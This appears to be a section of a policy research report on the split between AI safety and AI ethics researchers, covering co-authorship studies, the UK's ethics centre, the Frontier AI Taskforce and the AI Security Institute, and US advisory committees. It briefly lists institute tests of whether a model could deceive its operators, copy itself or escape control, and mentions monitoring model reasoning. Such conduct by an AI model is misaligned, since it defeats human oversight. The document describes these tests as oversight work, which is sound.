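Safety researchers and engineers have their own way of excluding ethics, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. An engineer told that a system should be just or inclusive may not know what to change in the model or its training. On this view, ethics researchers may be right about the harm but still have little to offer people who build or test systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe a cruder version, which dismisses ethics as non-technical and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future.

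Much ethics research is technical. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants from one group and 20% from another. Researchers can measure the gap, retrain the model to close it and calculate how much accuracy is lost. The difficult part is deciding whether equal error rates are the right goal, and engineers who ignore that question still make the decision by default.

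Some of them admit as much. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. One technical researcher they interviewed said the hard part was "defining what is a bad output", which this person's own work had assumed someone else had already done. Another criticised the field's obsession with a single metric, because nobody had shown that it measured what it was supposed to. The scoping argument is therefore a fair complaint about recommendations that stop at "justice", but a poor reason to exclude ethics researchers from writing the tests.

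Prestige also has some influence. One theorist told Bo and colleagues that if she did studies with human subjects, her peers would think she was there only because she was a woman. A single interview cannot show how common this worry is, but hers had nothing to do with whether the studies would produce useful evidence.

The safety side's other argument is about scale. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, and more if future generations are counted, as longtermists count them. Few present harms from AI come near that figure. Like the May statement, this is a case for expansion, because extinction would take a large share of any agenda that ranks problems by expected harm.

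The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. At one in a million, the expected toll falls to 8,000. Funders also need to consider how far the work would reduce the risk. A programme that removed a hundredth of the danger would save 80,000 expected lives on the first estimate and 80 on the second. Ethics researchers may also object to the calculation itself, because a person who loses a home to a faulty algorithm has a claim to redress however many other people are in danger. These objections do not justify treating the probability as zero, but they do mean that the scale argument cannot settle priorities unless people already agree on the risk and on how far funding can reduce it.

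Working researchers seem to disagree less than one would expect from the letters. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate the combined likelihood and severity of four scenarios. Respondents rated both human extinction and biased decisions as high risks, and those from technical, social and governance backgrounds gave similar ratings. The main difference was that governance researchers thought the scenarios more imminent. However, most respondents came from a conference designed to bring the two communities together, and people who avoid such events may well disagree more.

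### Who owns the word "safety"

Some people would end the quarrel by calling all of this work "safety". *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports reactions to this broader use of the word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction, wanted different names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for making bank loans fair. He suspected that researchers on bias were broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, asked, more mildly, that people worried about deepfakes say "deepfakes".

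Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always used the word broadly and that others were trying to narrow it. Each side accused the other of moving the boundary. Yudkowsky was defending the independence of a specialist field, while Nelson wanted rights and democracy included in a subject that had begun to attract public money.

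Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, disagree with both histories. They start from the definition used in safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Systemic injustice and existential risk are both additions to that definition, as are milder harms such as a chatbot's effect on a user's mood.

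The result depends largely on the starting point, because someone who began with the trust and safety teams would agree with Nelson. It is also odd to treat extinction as a new kind of harm when it is plainly harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli justify this by saying that existential risk now includes the loss of human agency as well as death.

Their account of what follows from a broad definition is more useful. A developer who argues that a system is safe has to specify which harms the argument covers, and for whom. The drawback is that safety comes to cover too much. After the Bletchley summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti compared the result to asking America's workplace safety regulator to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well. One person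 at a meeting of White House advisers also worried that conservatives would come to see work on bioweapons as "woke AI" if it shared a label with content moderation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most careful case for the broad definition of AI safety, which covers all research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They ask which definition would best explain what the field's research has in common, and which would do most to reduce harm.

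On the first question, they point out that much standard safety research concerns existing systems. A definition limited to future catastrophes would either exclude this work or include it depending on how the researchers describe it. Two teams could run the same experiment, and only the team that mentioned future systems would be doing "safety". The causes of harm also overlap. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

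On the second question, they argue that a narrow definition excludes some useful experts before anyone has compared what different experts can contribute. They say a broader field would not neglect catastrophe, because catastrophic risks would still come first wherever work on them prevented the most harm, though no longer automatically. They want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and they want political discussions of safety to include both kinds of researcher.

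The argument about common causes is persuasive, but the argument about priorities is less so because it assumes that someone can compare the merit of fairer lending with that of a slightly lower chance of extinction. The two communities disagree about that comparison. A broad field can also contain offices with narrow duties, just as different inspectors check a factory's wiring and its pay records.

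Ethics researchers may have a different reason for caution. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some questions fall outside even their definition, including who may legitimately hold power, what explanation a rejected applicant deserves, and what justice requires after harm is done. A government that accepted "it is all safety" could make preventing bias a goal and still get no advice about redress.

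Companies could exploit either a narrow or a broad definition of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a narrow one lets developers talk about distant catastrophes while resisting present-day rules. Fearnley and Habli relay the opposite worry, that if safety includes every desirable property, developers can present ordinary model improvements as progress on safety. Changing the definition will not prevent this unless someone outside the company also checks its claims.

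### Counting who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched a list of safety or ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They then linked any two researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1% were between researchers in the same community.

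Suppose A, B and C work on safety, and D, E and F on ethics. The three safety researchers have all written with one another, which makes three ties. E has written with D and with F, and C has written with D. Five of the six ties are therefore within a group, or 83%. Each group looks more open when taken alone, because the tie between C and D counts against both groups but appears only once in the total. Of the four ties that involve a safety researcher, three stay within safety (75%), and of the three that involve an ethics researcher, two stay within ethics (67%). The real figures follow the same pattern, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, so more than a quarter of each group's ties went outside it.

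If the six people had received their labels at random, any two of them would share a label only 40% of the time. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels in their network to make the same comparison, and found far more ties within groups than chance would produce.

The labels themselves are a problem, because one keyword from the other field is enough to class a researcher as mixed instead of purely safety or purely ethics. The paper that C and D wrote together counts towards both of their labels, so they cannot both be pure. If it contains only safety keywords, D, who otherwise writes about fairness, becomes "mixed". For the same reason no tie in the real network can join a purely safety researcher to a purely ethics one. The result therefore depends on how the count treats mixed researchers, who make up 51% of the network. In the example, the same six people can give three different answers:

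| Treatment of D, the mixed researcher | Ties within a group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Count D as an ethics researcher | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Count mixed researchers as a third group | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Leave D out | 4 of 4 | 100% |

Roytburg and Miller do not explain which treatment they chose. They seem to have assigned each mixed researcher to one side, as in the table's first row, since their three percentages then agree to the first decimal place. Whichever treatment they chose, co-authors tend to have similar labels because their joint papers help determine both labels. Shuffling removes that similarity, so the comparison with chance exaggerates how much researchers prefer their own side. A fairer test would take the labels from elsewhere, such as each researcher's department.

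The keywords are also crude. "Transparency" and "misinformation" count as ethics, while "testing" and "explainability" count as safety. In a trial on 225 papers, the keyword search had a false-positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model then removed most of the irrelevant papers, agreeing with human annotators more than 90% of the time, but the keywords still determined whether a paper counted as safety or ethics.

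The study's other well-known finding is that a few people connect the two communities. In the six-person network, the shortest path from any safety researcher to any ethics researcher runs through C and D, and if either of them left, the groups would lose contact. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers. In their detailed results, they count researchers instead, and find that the best-connected 5%, about 228 people, were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the groups.

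The divide between safety and ethics explains very little of this concentration. When the labels were shuffled at random, the top 5% still carried 86.4%. A few prolific authors connect almost everyone in this network, whatever their subject.

The distances between researchers also suggest a moderate separation. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers was even lower, at 15.0%, so the ethics community may be nearly as divided internally as it is from AI safety.

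Fewer than one paper in ten contained keywords from both lists. This is perhaps the plainest evidence of a divide, because it does not depend on how anyone classifies people, though the figure omits preprints and blog posts.

### Shared problems, separate people

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched 3,550 papers for problems that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both work on, even though the two groups rarely write together. They took the ethics papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences, and the safety papers from an earlier review and the output of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One of them read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and of remedy.

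They found seven kinds of risk that both communities study: opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use, badly specified systems, undocumented training data, and conditions that change after training. The two communities often ask different questions about the same risk. When conditions change, safety researchers usually ask whether the model still performs well, while ethics researchers usually ask whether it still treats groups fairly. With training data, ethics researchers ask where it came from and whether anyone had the right to use it, while safety researchers ask what the model has memorised.

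The remedies overlap less, though both communities try to learn what people value and build it into systems. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, a method Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics papers. An advisory body that appointed members from only one community would lack some of the other's methods as well as its opinions.

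The papers have grown more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. Safety researchers may have taken up social questions, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the cause could also be researchers' use of AI tools that make everyone's writing sound similar. Their method is also limited because one person's reading of an abstract cannot show how seriously a paper treats a subject, and almost any papers will seem to share common ground under a category as broad as "governance".

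They also describe four ways of handling the conflict:

- **Radical confrontation** means trying to discredit the other side. The exchange over the pause letter came close to this, although the Stochastic Parrots authors did say which recommendations they agreed with.
- **Disengagement** means refusing to discuss the differences, for instance by insisting on sticking to the technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence** means sharing a venue but dividing the subject, so that one side handles fairness and the other alignment. Problems that involve both can then go unnoticed.
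- **Critical bridging** means stating the disagreements openly while working together where possible, for example by designing tests jointly.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer bridging, and propose starting with shared problems rather than shared values. This is practical advice for researchers, but it is less help to a minister with one budget, because agreeing that both communities study benchmarks does not decide which benchmark to pay for. They accept that some disagreements will need political negotiation. They also concede that confrontation can be useful, because it exposes who counts as doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and because compromise sometimes weakens rules that both sides want.

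The main attempt so far to bridge the two communities is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which holds an annual conference for both. Roytburg and Miller welcome it but note that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like conferences to require technical and social scientists to write papers together for some sessions, and to have mixed panels judge the work.

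Bo and colleagues recruited most of their respondents from the 2026 conference. Although 77 of the 93 researchers identified with more than one research area, the technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did. Several interviewees said that the two communities had similar goals and that the real obstacle was finding one another. One philosopher said that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". Others described supervisors who discouraged research with human subjects, and one doctoral student was including social questions in a thesis that had to look like ordinary AI research.

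The interviewees valued the conference but were not satisfied with it. One thought it still reflected safety more than ethics because "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that the attempts to bridge the two communities "didn't quite work this year". Bo and colleagues warn that safety researchers might respond to such criticism by adding a few human subjects to a study for appearance's sake. The interviewee disappointed by the conference also thought that social scientists should approach safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation.

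## How a remit decides which experts qualify: the United Kingdom

Since 2018, British ministers have set the boundary between AI ethics and AI safety several times, usually by giving a new body a remit or changing an existing body's. They also published most of the members' names, so readers can check who joined and who left each time.

### The ethics centre and its two boards

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation came first. According to the UK government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics* (2018), it was to be an independent adviser that looked for gaps in the rules on data and AI, set out good practice and told ministers where they needed to act. One of its first projects was on bias in algorithmic decisions. Roger Taylor, the founder of a healthcare data company, chaired it. After an open competition, the Digital Secretary appointed eleven other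 members for two years. They included the Bishop of Oxford, the chief inspector of probation, a former chair of the communications regulator, a machine-learning researcher, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the fertility specialist Robert Winston and several people from technology companies.

Ministers changed the centre's role in September 2021. John Whittingdale, then minister for data, told Parliament in a written statement, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), that the centre would primarily put the government's data and AI policy into practice. He also decided not to give it a statutory basis, and said it would not have to report to Parliament separately from its department.

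The board changed too. Only four of the eleven founding members appear in the list that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published in *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021), and the philosopher and the bishop are not among them. The newcomers included a technologist from the software company VMware, the head of a technology office for London's boroughs and a director of the charity Citizens Advice. A moral philosopher is obviously useful for telling ministers what the rules should be, but helping councils and companies carry out a policy requires people with experience of running things. The remit may not be the whole explanation, because the first terms had expired and different ministers were in charge. But the board and the remit changed together, two years before the government turned to frontier AI.

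### Five days in September 2023

The ethics board met for the last time on 5 September 2023, while the government was preparing its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the published summary (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023), members warned that the term "AI safety" was ambiguous, and staff replied that for the summit and the government's new AI taskforce, "safety" referred to long-term frontier risks. When Whittingdale joined the meeting, the board said that this framing could be divisive. Members also feared that the centre's work on algorithmic transparency would run short of staff during the summit and taskforce "surge".

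Two days later the taskforce took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired it, said its mission was to build a research team that could evaluate risk from the most advanced systems. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) also announced an advisory board drawn mainly from AI research and national security. The ethics board closed on 9 September.

| Background | Ethics board at its closure | Taskforce board, 7 September 2023 |
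|---|---|---|
| AI research | Neil Lawrence (Cambridge), interim chair | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Paul Christiano (Alignment Research Center) |
| Technology business | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Martin Hosken (VMware) | Matt Clifford (Entrepreneur First), vice-chair |
| Algorithmic ethics | Rumman Chowdhury (formerly of Twitter) | None |
| Law | Marion Oswald (Northumbria), Mimi Zou (Oxford) | None |
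| Public services and consumers | Eddie Copeland (London boroughs), James Plunkett (Citizens Advice) | Helen Stokes-Lampard (family doctor) |
| National security | None | Matt Collins (deputy national security adviser), Anne Keast-Butler (GCHQ), Alex van Someren (chief scientific adviser for national security) |

Nobody sat on both boards. The clearest difference is in the last row. Three of the taskforce's seven advisers were serving security officials, including the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The taskforce had no lawyer and no specialist in discrimination. Stokes-Lampard was there to speak about the use of AI in medicine.

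The boards differed less in their ties to AI companies. The ethics board included Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, though Clark missed the final meeting. Anthropic calls itself an AI safety and research company and had promised the taskforce access to its models. Lawrence held a professorship named after DeepMind.

Hogarth's progress report indicates what the taskforce counted as expertise. In June, by his account, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than fifty years of experience between them, and Hogarth used this total to measure the state's capacity. A lawyer's career spent working on police databases would not have counted towards it. The taskforce did bring in the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to design "social evaluations" of frontier models. It was therefore open to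 social questions that could be turned into tests of a model.

This view of the problem predated the September remit. Hogarth had already called for a slower "race to God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* magazine, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* report published in The Star, includes Sunak's recollection that they said the pace of development surprised even them. It traces the institute that grew out of the taskforce to this meeting. On this evidence, company executives and a sympathetic investor did at least as much as academic safety researchers to define the problem.

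### Why the ethics board closed

Critics thought the government had shifted its focus from ethics to existential risk. The government did not announce the closure of the advisory board, which became widely known through The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. A former member told The Record that the taskforce was concerned with generative AI and with long-term security issues it had "yet to really define", whereas the centre had worked on tools already in use. Lawrence had "strong suspicions" about the decision and said nobody had discussed it with him beforehand.

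Viscount Camrose (2023), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, gave the official explanation to the House of Lords. He said that ministers had appointed the board for a fixed term, which ended that September, and that the centre would now consult a broader pool of expertise from across its department. The dates support this, but the expired term explains only why eight people left, not why ministers didn't recruit a new board, as they had when the first board's terms ended. Until officials said in about August that they were winding up the board, the former member had expected it to continue. Even in the official farewell, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), Oswald called the decision a "disbanding".

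A former senior official at the centre gave The Record a third explanation, that ministers had lost interest long before. By then the centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, who "weren't invested in what we were doing". Its standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms had made little progress in central government. This account fits ministers' decision in 2021 not to give the centre legal independence. Ministers were probably already neglecting the centre, and frontier AI gave them another priority when the centre was due for renewal.

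The board's closure also removed some useful procedures. Ministers had appointed its members through the standard public appointments process, and its terms of reference required the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to publish meeting summaries and a register of members' interests. Experts whom officials consult one at a time may give equally good advice on each project, but they are unlikely to jointly tell a minister, on the record, that a summit has the wrong framing.

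### Conflicts of interest

The taskforce's own members soon attracted criticism. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, examined their connections in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. It reported that:

- Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
- Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received or been promised about $10 million by Google since 2016.
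- Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and had advised Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, when it gave OpenAI $30 million.
- David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who was helping to plan the taskforce's work, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies.

Some of these connections are more serious than others. Clifford's company had taken money from the head of a laboratory whose models the taskforce would examine. Christiano would also have had a direct conflict if he still had a stake in OpenAI, but the department did not respond when The Citizens asked. A company grant to a large university institute is weaker evidence of a conflict, because industry money is common in AI research. Effective altruism is a set of beliefs rather than a financial interest, but its prominence among the advisers matters because people from one movement may share the same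 blind spots.

Hogarth gave the most concrete answer. He told a House of Lords committee that he had been "divesting a load of valuable positions", and he sold his stake in Anthropic. According to The Star, the company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and possibly $900 billion in May 2026, so the sale probably cost him a great deal. For everyone else, the taskforce promised to follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. The department did not tell The Citizens what that meant in practice.

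Members of the ethics board also had conflicts of interest. *CDEI Advisory Board*, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's public register of interests, lists Clark's shares in Anthropic, Hosken's shares in VMware, and Zou's part-ownership of a legal technology company.

### Bletchley and the broad remit

Arguments about who had been chosen continued at the summit on 1 and 2 November. Byline Times asked why the government would not tell the public who was attending and who was "being left out in the cold". The ethics board had already urged ministers to involve local government. Just before the summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity and saying that it marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a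 public say over data, coordinated the letter. Some critics did attend, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both study the social effects of AI. The complaint was therefore stronger on behalf of people who live or work with these systems than on behalf of the research institutes that write about them.

Sunak used the summit to turn the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Its remit was much broader than the September one. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that it would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four areas for early tests:

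- whether a model could help someone attack computer systems or acquire weapons;
- its effects on society, including privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and "systemic discrimination";
- how well its safeguards withstand attack;
- whether it could deceive its operators, copy itself or escape their control.

The institute's remit alone did not determine who was appointed, since it now justified adding a lawyer or a specialist in discrimination, but the institute inherited the taskforce's board and added neither. Its founding document also included plans to build on work by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose own board had closed two months earlier. The institute took on the centre's subjects but not its advisers, as psychologists had once done with phrenology.

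The AI Safety Institute put Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, in charge of its work on societal impacts, and its staff included behavioural and social scientists. They were well suited to experiments on how people respond to a chatbot, but studying how a benefits office uses an algorithm, and whether claimants can appeal, requires different skills.

### From "safety" to "security"

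Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, a few months before the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. His department was already addressing them through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for ways of reducing discrimination, and its work on AI assurance (methods of checking that a system does what it should).

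Both programmes had come from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose board discussed the planned competition at that last meeting. Kyle had in effect returned the work on bias to the centre's programmes, which no longer had a board to represent them.

The institute continued to study the risks of AI being used for chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also kept in its remit the possibility that danger could come "from the models themselves", citing the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had led. The new boundary separated harm by criminals, hostile states and uncontrolled models from harm that a bank or a council does through ordinary use of a biased system. It did not separate future harms from present ones, because fraud and child abuse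 are already happening. An intelligence officer has much more to contribute on the harms within this remit than a discrimination lawyer does.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the objections. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had promised to address. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethics. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported Hogarth's statement that the institute had focused on security from the start.

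Hogarth's statement does not match the 2023 remit, which named discrimination, but it describes the institute's practice better. The institute's early tests were mainly about misuse and loss of control, and its board had included the head of GCHQ since before the institute existed. The membership was narrow more than a year before the remit was narrowed. At least in this case, that counts against the expectation that narrowing a remit drives ethics specialists out, because few had ever joined.

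Heidy Khlaaf objected on other grounds. A specialist in safety-critical systems, she had led the security firm Trail of Bits' work with the taskforce in 2023 and was now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence. But she warned that superficial tests in the name of security could clear such systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. The AI Security Institute has since expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. Khlaaf's objection is part of a dispute within safety engineering about whether the tests are reliable, which bringing bias back into the remit would not settle.

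### Staff and research since the change

The AI Security Institute has grown, but the published figures do not show how many of its staff study social questions. About a year after Bletchley, it had more than 30 technical researchers. The Star reported that by May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of public money. The first figure covers only technical researchers, so the staff did not necessarily triple.

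The AI Security Institute still does social research. Its listed research areas include human influence (how AI could change people's views or reduce their autonomy) and societal resilience, alongside cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control and autonomy. Its researchers ran large experiments on political persuasion, published in *Science*, and found that chatbots can change people's opinions.

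So manipulation remained from the 2023 list of effects on society, but discrimination did not. One likely reason is that persuasion is easy to treat as a capability of frontier models, and experimenters can measure it. Ministers can also see it as a threat to elections. A biased hiring system, by contrast, may be ordinary software, and the harm depends heavily on how the employer uses it. Kyle's assurance that the work would not change is roughly right about what the institute had been doing, but wrong about what it had said it would do. Counting its papers by subject before and after February 2025 would be a fairer test than comparing headings.

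### Who runs the institute in 2026

Oliver Ilott, a civil servant from the prime minister's office, led the taskforce and then the institute. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, had replaced him. The appointment suited a security remit. In August 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete was the new director, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer.

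De Zoete and Burnikell were both involved from the start. As Sunak's adviser on AI, de Zoete led the work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell was head of safety in the original taskforce (UK government, *Nate Burnikell*). Jade Leung, who helped build the institute as its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September and was also made security adviser to a new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Andy Burnham set up this taskforce after becoming prime minister. It is separate from the 2023 taskforce and works mainly on growth and public services. Ilott leads it (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

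People who built the institute under a Conservative prime minister were still in charge, or close by, under the second Labour one. Haas expected an epistemic community to last by placing its members in government posts. This case fits his account imperfectly, since de Zoete, Ilott and Burnikell are advisers and administrators rather than AI researchers. They may owe their influence as much to knowing how Whitehall works as to any shared theory of what makes AI dangerous.

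The institute has also moved closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 Burnham broke up the science department, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* put the institute in the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector. (In late November the institute's website still listed the old department.) The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce them. That mission is broad enough to include bias, so apart from the institute's name, the limit comes from Kyle's letter and the choices of the people who run it.

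Its access was plain on 30 November, when Burnham read a committee of senior MPs passages from a letter De Zoete and Burnikell had sent him the day before (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The letter said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Also on 30 November, Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

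That is unusually fast for official advice, though the letter may not have been the cause. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, pointed out that his committee had published many of the same principles two weeks earlier. Parliament has found it harder to reach the institute. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation.

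### A separate panel for responsible AI

The government has had an advisory body on AI ethics again since 2 March 2026, when the Responsible AI Advisory Panel first met. According to *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, the Government Digital Service, which builds the government's digital services, asks the panel for strategic advice, good practice and "constructive challenge" to the way government develops AI products. The chair is Jeni Tennison, executive director of Connected by Data, one of the groups that protested about Bletchley. The fourteen other members include Lawrence, the last chair of the old ethics board.

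The membership is broader than any earlier body's, but few members are researchers. Lawrence and Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton are professors of AI. Others come from the Trades Union Congress, the Local Government Association, Lloyds Banking Group, the parents' website Mumsnet, Girlguiding and the Tony Blair Institute. Such people know how services fail the public, and Collins and Evans would value their direct experience. Fewer of these members could test an algorithm for discrimination themselves. For responsible AI, the government has set up something closer to a council of users and practitioners than to the laboratory it created for AI safety.

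Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, spoke at the panel's first meeting. The *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary minutes* (2026) describe members agreeing how to work and which projects to examine first. The panel is new and has had little time to change anything, but it is already in a different part of government from the institute. When Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, he sent the Government Digital Service, and with it the panel's parent body, to the culture department. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government noted that the AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service. The panel can still influence the engineers who build public services, since the Government Digital Service includes the government's AI incubator,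 but it will find it harder to reach the people who set AI policy.

Araujo and colleagues defended a narrow safety institute by arguing that other bodies could deal with other harms. The British division of work leaves a gap between the institute and the panel. For example, a frontier model sold to employers might treat job applicants unfairly. The institute does not focus on bias, and the panel's goals concern AI that the government develops, so the case would fall to the assurance programme Kyle mentioned or to an ordinary regulator.

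Testing frontier models is expensive and needs engineers on salaries of up to £145,000, so the two bodies do not need equal budgets. With equal access, the panel could warn the prime minister as quickly as de Zoete did and see test results relevant to public services. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and the panel's published goals give its members no right to see that research.

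## How appointments, funding and dismissals shape US bodies

British ministers changed who counted as an expert mainly by writing and rewriting remits, while American presidents and cabinet secretaries have more often done it by appointing and removing people. Federal law requires balanced advisory committees but leaves presidents and secretaries a lot of freedom to decide what balance means.

### The duty to be "fairly balanced"

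The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders who advise the federal government. Under the text published by the General Services Administration, a law that sets up a committee must require its membership to be "fairly balanced" in points of view and in relation to the committee's work. The law must also guard against improper influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. These duties clearly bind committees that Congress creates. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, note that the duties apply to committees set up by the executive branch only "to the extent they are applicable", and that the Act never defines that extent.

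Outsiders have had little success challenging the balance of advisory committees in court. In the 1980s five consumer organisations and a group representing older people sued because a federal committee on microbes in food had no consumer representative. According to Judge Edwards's opinion in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, the district court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had "no specific evidence" that the committee neglected their viewpoints. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1989, with Edwards dissenting in part. Judges have generally either declined to review a committee's balance or deferred heavily to the agency, because they can find no usable standard in the wording of the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

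The reference to the committee's work weakens the duty further, because an agency that sets a committee a technical task can argue that it only needs a balance of technical experts. A civil rights group left off a panel on AI and pathogens would have a weak case, because the official who wrote the remit had already decided which viewpoints were relevant.

Appointment rules vary widely among three federal bodies that advise on AI. Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in a 2020 law. The secretary of commerce consults six other senior officials, then appoints members from people nominated by the public. Members serve three-year terms.

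The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board had much less protection. President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set it up, and the department's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) let the secretary remove members at will. The secretary also chaired the board and, citing "the sensitive nature of the subject matter", exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The department promised a "balanced membership", but no outsider could have enforced that promise. Members served as representatives of their organisations, not as temporary government employees, so the conflict-of-interest law for such employees did not apply to them.

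The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises on science in general. The president personally chooses its members, and the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named the first of them on 25 March 2026.

### Counting the members

The membership lists come from the U.S. Department of Commerce for NAIAC, SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) for the homeland security board, and FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter for biologists, for PCAST. The table counts each person once, by the post they held when the government announced the appointment. Anyone who works for a company or invests for a living counts as a company member, whatever their specialism. The others count under safety or ethics only if that is the main subject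 of their research or the main purpose of their organisation. The table excludes officials who co-chair PCAST.

| Body | Members | Company | AI safety research | Ethics or civil rights | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIAC, 2022 | 27 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Homeland security AI board, 2024 | 22 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| PCAST, March 2026 | 13 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

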